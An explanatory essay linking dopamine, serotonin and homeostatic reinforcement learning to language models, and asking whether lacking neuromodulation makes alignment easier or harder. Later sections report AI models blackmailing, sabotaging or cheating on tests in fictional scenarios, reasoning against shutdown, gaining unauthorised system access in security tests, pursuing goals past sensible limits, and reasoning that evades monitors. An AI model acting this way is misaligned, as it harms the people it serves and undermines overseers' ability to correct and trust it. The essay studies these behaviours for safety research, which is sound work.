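One proposal is that bursts of dopamine carry the familiar part of the reward prediction error, while tonic serotonin carries the average reward r̄ that is subtracted from it. Suppose an animal has received a reward of 2 at every step for a long time, so that r̄ is 2, the predicted values of successive states are equal, and the error is 0. If the rewards stop, the error drops to −2 and stays negative until the average has come down. This sustained negative error resembles frustration. By symmetry, tonic dopamine would signal the average punishment, and bursts of serotonin might signal errors in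 predicting punishment.

Much of the evidence came from drug studies. Raising serotonin tends to suppress the eating and reward-seeking that dopamine promotes, but there was less evidence that dopamine inhibits the serotonin system.

Boureau and Dayan call the 2002 account, which Dayan co-wrote, "not tenable". It leaves out inborn reactions, such as approaching food or freezing at a threat, which can override what an animal has learned. Newer experiments had also separated whether an outcome is good or bad from whether the animal acts or holds back. For example, an animal may act vigorously to escape a predator or hold back while it waits for food. Boureau and Dayan therefore use two dimensions, valence and action, instead of a single scale from punishment to reward. They associate dopamine with vigour in hungry animals and serotonin with quiet behaviour in sated ones, which would give serotonin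 a part in stopping.

### Serotonin and patience

Doya's link between serotonin and the discount factor γ fits the finding that animals wait longer for a reward when light stimulates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) describes experiments that complicate this link. Mice had to keep their noses in a hole until food arrived. Stimulation prolonged these waits, but it did not prolong pokes made for no reward or slow the mice as they walked to the food. The effect was largest when food was likely but its timing was uncertain.

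A higher γ does not easily explain this pattern, so the researchers proposed that serotonin raises a mouse's confidence that food is coming. Let p be that confidence at the start, and F the share of deliveries that would normally have happened by now. The probability that food is still on its way is

p(1 − F) / (p(1 − F) + 1 − p)

Suppose the mice have waited long enough that 90% of deliveries would have happened. A mouse that started with p = 0.75 should now put the chance of food at 23%, while one that started with p = 0.95 should put it at 66% and may keep waiting. If food always arrives at exactly three seconds, both mice should give up soon after that, so the higher starting probability makes little difference.

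The effect also depends on where the serotonin goes. Stimulating the serotonin fibres in the orbitofrontal cortex prolonged waiting nearly as much as stimulating the dorsal raphe. In the medial prefrontal cortex, stimulation prolonged waiting only when the timing was uncertain, and in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, it had no effect on waiting. In another laboratory's task, however, stimulating the nucleus accumbens made animals choose larger, later rewards more often.

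Serotonin's effects on mood and movement are just as varied. Stimulating the median raphe increased anxiety-like behaviour. In some studies but not others, stimulating the dorsal raphe made mice prefer the place where they received it. Dorsal raphe stimulation also reduced walking in an open space but increased movement in mice hanging by the tail.

Doya and colleagues suggest that all this began with one ancient signal for how much time and how many resources are available. An animal with plenty of both can learn slowly, explore, wait and plan ahead. This is a large change from Doya's original scheme, in which serotonin affected only one of the four quantities rather than all of them. Doya and colleagues acknowledge that many observations do not fit. The proposal also predicts so many effects that it will be hard to test as a whole.

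### Reward as the reduction of a need

None of these theories explains why food is rewarding in the first place. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides what counts as a reward, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body. Each regulated variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point. The drive is a measure of how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the resulting fall in drive:

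reward = drive before − drive after

Take one variable with a set point of 100, and let the drive be the squared distance from it. A meal that adds 30 then has these effects:

| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,600 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 100 | 1,500 |
| 85 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| 90 | 100 | 400 | −300 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a starving animal, less so to a hungry one and aversive to one that is nearly full. The animal doesn't need a separate rule for when to stop, because eating removes the reward of eating more.

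Needs can also compete, so thirst can make food less attractive. Suppose the drive is the straight-line distance between an animal's current state and its set points for food and water. For an animal that needs only food, a meal that cuts the food deficit from 40 to 10 is worth 30. If the animal also has a water deficit of 30, the same meal cuts the distance from 50 to 31.6, so it is worth only 18.4.

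Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided it discounts future rewards. Suppose an animal at 60 can go straight to 100, or first drop to 20 and then go to 100. With squared distance as before, the direct route earns 1,600. The detour earns −4,800 and then 6,400, which also adds up to 1,600, so without discounting the animal would have no reason to avoid the dangerous drop to 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second reward is worth only 5,760, so the detour is worth 960 and the animal takes the direct route.

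An older experiment with thirsty animals partly supports the theory and partly corrects it. The animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that put the same amount directly into the stomach. Yet how sated they became depended on the total amount of water, however it was delivered. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain uses taste to estimate how much drive will fall, and rewards the animal before the body has absorbed anything. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why animals like saccharin even though it has no calories.

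Language models have nothing like this by default. Sinmez and colleagues note that nervous systems evolved inside organisms that already had to maintain their metabolism and repair themselves, whereas engineers build artificial networks to turn inputs into outputs. In ordinary training with rewards, a correct answer receives the same reward the thousandth time as the first.

### Models that report their motivation

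Language models have consistent preferences between tasks. Nahum and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, while repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, got low ratings. When the researchers asked twice, the two ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. In separate sessions, each model had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. Tasks that a model chose consistently had ratings about 12 points higher than those it rejected. Ratings given before a task correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model, and ratings given afterward correlated at 0.41.

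Promising a $1,000 reward in the prompt raised these ratings, and warning that effort would make no real difference lowered them. Discouraging prompts also made the work shorter and worse, but encouraging ones did not consistently improve it.

The results are good evidence about what the models pursue, but not about a motivational state. A model may give a task a low rating and also do it poorly because it is bad at that task, with no state connecting the two. Because the ratings and choices came from separate sessions, their agreement must come from the fixed weights and the task descriptions. An animal's interest in food changes after a meal, so a comparable test would give a model fifty coding tasks in one session and check whether it then preferred something else.

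Measurements inside the network do not clearly show that models prefer tasks because they find them pleasant. Peiris describes results from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview and other models, for which Anthropic compared activity along emotion directions with task preference. Preference correlated fairly consistently with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but not with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic interpreted this as heightened engagement.

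### Value signals inside language models

An agent that adjusts its efforts needs some estimate of how well it is doing, and language models seem to contain one. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a model's residual stream whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then removed the network's least important inputs and found that fewer than 1% of the entries in the residual stream were enough for the prediction. They call these entries value neurons.

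Predictions made before the model had written anything were modestly accurate. Given one question that the model would get right and one that it would get wrong, they ranked the two correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for predictions based on the length of the question alone.

Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer to zero cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the score between 73.4% and 77%. Zeroing the value neurons barely reduced the model's accuracy on simple factual questions.

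Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with the few unusually large entries in the residual stream. Many models depend on such entries for normalisation, so removing them could do general damage. The results on factual questions are only weak evidence against this explanation, because small errors have more chance to accumulate in a mathematical solution, which may take hundreds of tokens, than in a factual answer, which takes a few.

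They also looked for a counterpart to dopamine's prediction error. At the end of each paragraph of a solution, they let the model finish the problem many times and counted how often it succeeded. If it succeeds in 30% of attempts before a paragraph and 80% after it, the paragraph has a prediction error of +0.5, ignoring discounting. A small set of entries, which they call dopamine neurons, predicted these errors. In one example, an entry peaked when the model found a key step, and in another it dipped when the model made a mistake. The researchers then had models write four versions of each next paragraph and used the dopamine neurons to choose which one to keep. Average accuracy on the mathematics test was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random.

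These signals resemble the V and δ of reinforcement learning, but "value" here means the chance of a correct answer, which does not depend on any need. The researchers used the signal to choose between paragraphs, and their experiments do not show whether models themselves use it to try harder, persist or stop. In the brain, dopamine also changes synapses, whereas these entries do not change the model's weights while it is in use.

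### "Desperate" as a drive

Activity along the "desperate" direction in Claude looks more like a regulated variable. In the impossible programming task that Sofroniew and colleagues used, it rose after each failure, jumped when the model considered cheating, and fell once a trick passed the tests. It also rose deep into another coding session, when the model noticed how much it had used of its token budget, which is the closest thing in these examples to a bodily resource that runs low.

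The case for calling this a drive depends on four premises, with unequal support.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The activity rises while a goal is unmet and falls when it is met | Good, in the episodes that Anthropic has described |
| Higher activity makes the model take more extreme measures | Good, since steering increased cheating and blackmail |
| Those measures bring the activity down again | Some, since it fell after the trick worked |
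| The fall itself rewards the model | None |

The first three premises describe a feedback loop, as in a thermostat. Homeostatic reinforcement learning also needs the fourth, because an animal learns to repeat whatever lowered its drive. If the fourth premise doesn't hold, "desperate" could affect what the model does without the model acting to reduce it.

The rise and fall in the direction's activity has a simpler explanation. A programmer who keeps failing becomes desperate and is relieved when the tests pass. A model that has learned from human writing may represent how a person in that situation would feel, and then write what such a person would do. The direction also becomes active when the model reads about somebody else's desperation, which is odd for a drive, because drives such as hunger normally depend on the animal's own needs.

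Peiris thinks the "desperate" direction may track situations instead of feelings, based partly on the episode in which a model presented an incorrect proof. Activity along the direction rose during the genuine attempts and dropped when the model settled on a trivial approach, setting the free variables to zero. It rose again only briefly, when the model doubted this approach. Peiris argues that the activity must have followed the change of situation, because the model had not achieved anything.

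The drive reading can still be defended, because a drive that falls with expected success would behave just as "desperate" did. In thirsty animals too, the reward comes from the taste of water, before the need has gone, and saccharin is rewarding although it meets no need.

Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, stronger desperation should have made the text look desperate, but it often did not. This argument is less persuasive, because motivation can affect behavior without showing in language. For example, hunger can change what people buy without changing how they talk.

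Physiologists face a similar problem when studying animals. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that when brain activity changes with an animal's internal state, it is unclear whether the activity represents that state or the drive computed from it.

More steering of the usual kind will not distinguish the two readings, since both predict that strengthening "desperate" will make a model act like a desperate person. Peiris proposes checking whether features related to reward hacking become active before "desperate" does, which would suggest that desperation is a by-product. But that order would not rule out a drive, which could strengthen a plan the model was already considering.

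A better test would adapt the experiment with the two water keys. Researchers could give a model two tools that have equivalent descriptions and always return the same text. After each use of the first tool, they would steer "desperate" down for a while, and after each use of the second, they would steer equally strongly in a random direction. The model would write only its next choice of tool, so that its own text couldn't reveal how it had been steered. It should come to prefer the first tool if a fall in "desperate" is rewarding, and have no preference if the direction only represents how a person would feel. A preference would be strong evidence for a drive, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence against it, because a model with frozen weights may be unable to learn from a change in its own activations.

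### Agents with an added state

Some developers have added an internal state to language-model agents instead of looking for one. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes agents with simulated hormones. When an agent's "cortisol" passes a threshold, the program adds a sentence to its prompt about a strong feeling of guilt and an impulse to correct the mistake. The cortisol level therefore only determines when the model receives an instruction that already contains the response. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) similarly criticizes D2A, an agent with simulated desires, because its desires come from text prompts rather than from a lasting deficit.

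*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, by Sukesh Subaharan, gives an agent a state with inertia. A program outside the model keeps three numbers for valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of control), and describes them to a 7-billion-parameter model at every turn. After each exchange, a word-counting tool estimates the emotion e in the latest text. The program then updates the state a and its velocity u:

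u ← μu + (1 − μ)(e − a)

a ← a + u

The number μ sets the inertia. Suppose the valence is −0.5 and has been falling by 0.2 a turn when a friendly exchange scores +0.5. With μ = 0, the valence jumps to 0.5. With μ = 0.8 it rises only to −0.46, and with μ = 0.95 it keeps falling, to −0.64.

Subaharan ran the same 25-turn conversation five times in each condition. The user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. A conversation counted as recovered if valence became positive at any point after its lowest value. Hysteresis, the area between the path down and the path back, measures how much the state depends on its past.

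| Condition | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| State without inertia | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Inertia of 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Inertia of 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

The first row makes the memoryless agent look worse than it was, because its valence stayed near zero throughout and it had no real dip to recover from. Its hysteresis was zero by definition. Moderate inertia gave the agent something like a mood that could pass, but with an inertia of 0.95 the agent fell into a deep dip and was still in it when the conversation ended.

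The second row is the most surprising. With μ = 0, the state is the latest estimate, so the program stores nothing older. This agent differed from the memoryless one because the program reported the state back to the model. Its dip and recovery must therefore have come from that feedback and the conversation so far, not from a slow internal variable.

This state does not regulate itself either. Every run that recovered did so at turn 14, when the user became friendly. The state moves towards the tone of the latest exchange and has no set point. A need would have to depend on something the agent can run short of, such as tokens, money or time. A developer could give each of these a set point and train the agent by rewarding reductions in drive. Such an agent would work hard when its supplies were low and work less once it had enough, which could also matter for its safety.

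## Whether the lack of neuromodulation makes alignment easier or harder

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act as its developers and users intend without causing harm. An agent with needs might be safer because it would stop once it had enough, or it might be more dangerous because it would protect its supplies. Ordinary language models have neither such needs nor a broadcast state that they maintain themselves. There are arguments both that this makes them easier to align and that it makes them harder.

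### A fresh start in every conversation

There is no standard argument that the lack of neuromodulation makes alignment easier, but one can be made from how models run. The weights stay frozen and each conversation starts with an empty cache, so an hour of insults from one user doesn't affect how the model treats the next. If a bad state can cause bad behaviour, clearing it between conversations removes one cause. It also makes testing easier, because researchers can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times from an identical starting point, which they can't do with an animal that remembers earlier trials.

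This advantage shrinks when an agent's work spans several conversations. Many agents write notes to a memory file and read them at the start of the next session. If an agent has noted that six repairs failed and the deadline is tomorrow, the new session begins with the kind of text that activates the "desperate" direction. But a developer can read and edit the file, unlike a person's mood.

A single long run can also go wrong. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models ran a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that derailed, for example into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. The failures did not clearly coincide with the model's context filling up, so a shortage of memory probably did not cause them. Newer models may cope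 better, but a bad stretch of text still does not fade by itself as an animal's stress response normally does.

### No hunger, but still a reason to survive

Alignment might also be easier because a language model has no bodily needs that compete with its instructions. Animals and people often misbehave to meet their own needs, such as food or safety.

A model has no body, but its instructions can still give it a reason to survive. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that models that chose blackmail in Anthropic's fictional tests often reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from pursuing the goal in their instructions.

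Similar problems have occurred outside fiction. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without the usual safeguards in security tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

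Models can also learn human reactions to danger from text. Developers can't specify how an assistant should behave in every situation, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Models may also learn such reactions from fiction about AI. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. A model may therefore act as if it had a survival drive even though it has none.

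### Setting the state from outside

The third argument for "easier" is that developers can set a model's state directly, and more precisely than psychiatrists can control a patient's noradrenaline. Developers can write the system prompt, choose the effort level and, if they have access to the model's activations, steer it. Steering towards "calm" eliminated blackmail in Anthropic's test, and capping activations along the Assistant Axis reduced harmful replies.

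However, other people can use the same controls. Anyone with an open-weight model can steer it towards "desperate" as easily as towards "calm". An attacker who gets text into a model's context can also influence its state without access to any settings. The brain partly resists such interference by regulating its own noradrenaline. Steering can also have side effects, such as the changes in refusals after preventative steering.

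Developers have control over a model because they can read and change every number in it, not because it lacks neuromodulation. If a model did have a broadcast signal, they could set that too, perhaps more easily, because there would be only one number to set.

### Knowing when to stop

The best-known argument for "harder" concerns satiation. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have homeostatic goals, with set points like those of the body. Applied to language models, the argument is as follows:

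1. An agent that maximises a quantity with no upper limit always has a reason to continue.
2. Animals mostly avoid this, because each of their needs has a level that is enough, and going far beyond it is harmful.
3. Language models have no internal signal like satiety.
4. Therefore, language-model agents are more likely to pursue a goal past the point at which a person would stop.

The first premise holds if the agent loses nothing it cares about by continuing. The second is only partly true, since people with working neuromodulators overeat, become addicted and pursue wealth without limit. Pihlakas accepts that some goals, such as money, have no natural upper limit. For these he relies on diminishing returns, where each additional unit is worth less than the last.

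The third premise is true of bodily satiety, but a model can learn from examples when a job is finished, and most answers do end at a sensible point. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the conclusion holds.

### The BioBlue experiments

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four simple tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model received as text the current numbers and a reward for its last action. The tasks simplify those in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), where agents also have to move around a grid.

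| Task | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Consume a resource without damaging its regrowth | One model consumed too little, and the other consumed too much but did not exhaust the resource |
| One need | Keep one variable near its target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent variables near their targets | Both models often pushed one variable far past its target, and sometimes neglected the other |
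| Two unlimited goals | Divide a limited harvest between goals with diminishing returns | Both models often put everything into one goal, but did much better when told to balance |

Balance matters in the last task because each goal gains less from each additional unit. Suppose a model can harvest 10 units per step, and each of two goals is worth the square root of the amount it receives. Putting all 10 units into one goal earns 3.16, while an even split earns 4.47. If the values were proportional to the amounts, any split would earn the same, so balancing would have no benefit.

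The failures usually came after a period of success, while the context was still far from full, and the models seldom recovered. In the task with two needs, one model consumed more at each step than at the step before, despite falling rewards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models came to resemble runaway optimisers, rather than merely becoming confused. Such optimisers maximise one quantity at the expense of everything else.

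The results support the satiation argument less well than this suggests. Both models kept a single variable near its target using only the numbers in the text, but they could not reliably balance two variables over a long run. If they failed because they lacked satiety, they should also have failed with one variable.

Pihlakas and colleagues list several possible explanations. The models may have imitated their own recent actions, or reverted to a tendency to maximise that they learned in training. Their training may have summed different rewards in a way that did not favour balance. Long repetition may also have shifted their activations towards something like boredom or stress.

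Self-imitation is the simplest explanation, because it fits both the growing consumption and the lack of recovery. After ten increases in a row, an eleventh is a likely continuation. Self-imitation also fits the pointless cycles that the models sometimes fell into in the sustainability task. To test this explanation, researchers could show the model only the current numbers and the instructions at each step, without the history of its actions. If the failures disappeared, limiting the influence of that history would be enough to prevent them, without adding a satiety signal.

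Both models date from 2024 and were small versions even then, so the experiments are weak evidence about current models. The 2026 security incidents are more recent evidence that models can pursue a task too far. But it is not clear that satiety would have prevented them or the blackmail, because satiety reduces effort after a goal has been met. The models did harm while their goals were unmet, which is when a homeostatic agent would also try hardest.

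### Innate circuits for social motives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes a different argument in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex and the striatum, learns almost everything it knows during life. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that supply rewards and other signals, and so steer what the larger part learns to want. (This is unrelated to steering with directions.)

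Byrnes argues that compassion, the wish for approval and other social motives depend on some of these innate circuits. A system that could learn as well as a brain but lacked these circuits would learn what people want without caring about it. He compares such a system to a sociopath.

His concern is mainly about future AI that learns as a brain does. A language model first learns to predict human text, so it can acquire habits of kindness from people, whose own social motives came from innate circuits. These habits need not be superficial, since even a base model, which has had no assistant training, represents human emotions in an organized way.

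The remaining worry is that these habits may weaken as developers do more training that rewards results. There is little evidence either way. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their alignment training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that later training was also meant to make models harmless. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating, and that case matters more for Byrnes's argument.

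Even if Byrnes is right, adding a broadcast signal would not solve the problem. Dopamine and other neuromodulators help send the rest of the brain signals about what matters, but people are social because of how their innate circuits respond to other people. People who feel little compassion still have serotonin and noradrenaline. Byrnes regards how these social circuits work as an unsolved problem, so engineers could not simply copy them.

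### Whether good conduct spreads

A neuromodulatory state can change behaviour in many situations at once. For example, hunger affects what a roundworm does wherever it finds food. Without a shared state, good conduct that a language model learns in one kind of situation might not carry over to others. Lindsey (2026) offers some support for this worry in *Interpretability team priorities update*, where he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

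Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it then chose, in fictional dilemmas, to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training | Size in tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The AI faces a similar dilemma and does not misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
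| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | About 1% or less |

The last result is the most interesting because the examples were conversations in which the model took no actions, while the tests had it act as an agent with tools. On a broader automated audit, the model also did better than models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal, and when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why), the rate of misconduct was 19%.

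In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories gave the AI character good "mental health", such as staying calm in a hard conversation or managing self-criticism. About 12,000 such stories reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although few if any were about blackmail. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological content was responsible, because any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

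Good conduct can therefore spread widely in a model without neuromodulators, though it does not always do so. Bad conduct can spread too. For example, training on insecure code produced a model that behaved like a villain in unrelated conversations. Models evidently have shared internal structure through which training in one area affects another, and a character is a plausible candidate for that structure. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught two models different descriptions of how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training, and found that they could end up with different values. How far a lesson spreads therefore depends partly on how the model already understands the character it is playing.

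Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey tested neuromodulation, so their work cannot show that its absence causes poor generalisation. Evidence from animals doesn't clearly support this explanation either. A broadcast signal spreads a temporary state, such as hunger, but behaving well across situations requires lasting knowledge of what to do in each one. For example, a person who is calm both at home and at work may still be honest only at home.

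### One gauge or many

A single broadcast state would also give safety researchers one signal to monitor. If it rose before many kinds of misconduct, they could track it throughout a task and set an alarm for when it passed a threshold. Without such a state, they have to choose among many directions whose activity changes from phrase to phrase. Reading all 171 of Anthropic's emotion directions at one layer during a 10,000-token answer would produce 1.7 million numbers.

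Even so, Sofroniew and colleagues think emotion directions could serve as an early warning. A model can become "desperate" in many situations, so monitoring the "desperate" direction could catch misconduct that nobody had anticipated. A sudden rise in its activation could trigger a closer check of the model's output.

Such a monitor is most valuable when the text shows no sign of a problem. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating even when the model's reasoning seemed calm, and Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative as models improve. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read activations directly.

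False alarms are likely to be a problem. Suppose a model cheats in one task out of 10,000, and the "desperate" direction rises sharply in 90% of those tasks and in 1% of honest ones. In a million tasks, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 cheating cases but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The monitor would still be useful for deciding which tasks deserve a second, more intensive check. Using only the directions for the current speaker's emotions would prevent some alarms caused by a distressed user, but not those caused by a desperate character in a story the model is writing.

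A single broadcast state would be simpler to record than many local readings, but it could be ambiguous. A person's noradrenaline rises during exercise and in an argument as well as during a robbery, so an observer could not tell from a high level which of these was happening. Local readings are harder to use but can be more specific. Monitoring is therefore only a modest reason to want neuromodulation in a language model.

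Developers also have to be careful how they use the readings. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to mask them, leaving the underlying representations in place. They prefer models that show such states openly. They also suggest selecting pretraining text that depicts healthy ways of handling emotion, which would change the model's underlying reactions.

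### Homeostatic goals by design

Pihlakas proposes to address runaway goals by giving an agent several targets at once and penalising it for the squared distance from each. Because the penalty grows faster than the distance, the agent should attend to whichever need is furthest from its target and rest when all are close. It should also have little reason to resist a person who changes a target, especially if its goals include being agreeable and not harming its operators.

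An agent with a limited goal might still go to extremes to be certain of meeting it. For example, an agent that must have 100 paperclips in a bin might face a 1% risk that someone will steal ten of them. If the penalty is the square of the shortfall, the expected penalty is 1% of 10², or 1. A guard that sets back the agent's other goals by 0.5 is therefore worth having. Once the risk is down to 0.01%, the expected penalty is only 0.01, and a second guard that sets those goals back by the same amount is not worth having. The agent stops adding protection because more would harm its other goals too much.

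Critics reply that the agent could avoid these drawbacks by creating a copy of itself that cares only about the paperclips and letting the copy build a fortress. A defender can answer that the copy's actions would harm the agent's other goals, so a well-designed agent would not create it. This holds only if the agent foresees the harm and its goals are sensitive to it. Homeostatic goals reduce one reason for extreme behaviour but do not guarantee moderation.

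Pihlakas acknowledges several other difficulties. An agent that balanced its needs at every moment would waste time running between food and water. A need that could never be met would always be the furthest from its target, and so could dominate the agent's behaviour. It is also unclear how to make an agent neither resist changes to its targets nor try to bring them about.

### Machines with feelings

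The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio go further in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They propose building robots from soft materials that can be damaged, with sensors that detect threats to the robot's body. Such a robot would have something at stake in what it did, and would need an equivalent of feelings to keep itself in good condition. Man and Damasio suggest two provisional rules for it, to feel good and to feel empathy.

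The second rule is necessary because a machine that only looked after itself might be selfish. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) explores how empathy could work in simulated agents. In one version, an agent can fetch food and either eat it or carry it to a partner that cannot reach it. Each agent's energy has a set point of 0, falls by 0.003 at every step, and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The drive is the square of the energy level. The simulation ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

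Suppose the agent is at 0 and its partner is at −0.6. Eating would raise the agent's own drive from 0 to 0.01. Feeding the partner would cut the partner's drive from 0.36 to 0.25, but an agent concerned only with its own drive would gain nothing. If the agent also counts the partner's drive as its own, feeding the partner is worth 0.11. In the simulations, agents learned to help when their partner's need affected their own state, but not when they could only observe it.

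This supports the idea that empathy has to affect motivation, but the agents and their world are very simple. By the same arithmetic, if the agent itself were at −0.8, eating would be worth 0.15, so it would feed itself first. Putting itself first when its own supplies run low would be a new fault in an AI system that is supposed to serve people.

An agent also has to recognise need in others. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent learns how its own emotional displays relate to its internal state and uses this to interpret its partner's displays. The method depends on the agent and its partner being alike. A human user could also fake distress to get help the agent should refuse, as people already try to do with language models.

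Adding feelings would also bring more serious risks. An agent that needs energy or an intact body has a direct reason to avoid being shut down, whereas present models seem to have only indirect reasons, such as an unfinished task. Whoever controls the agent's supplies could use them to control it. If the feelings were real, developers would have created something that could suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2021 for a moratorium until 2050 on research that knowingly risks creating artificial suffering.

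Developers can get much of the benefit of homeostasis without these risks. They can give an agent targets for the money it spends, the number of files it changes or the time it takes, without giving it a target for its own survival. Where a limit is important, a separate program can enforce it by cutting off the agent's access, whatever the agent's goals are.
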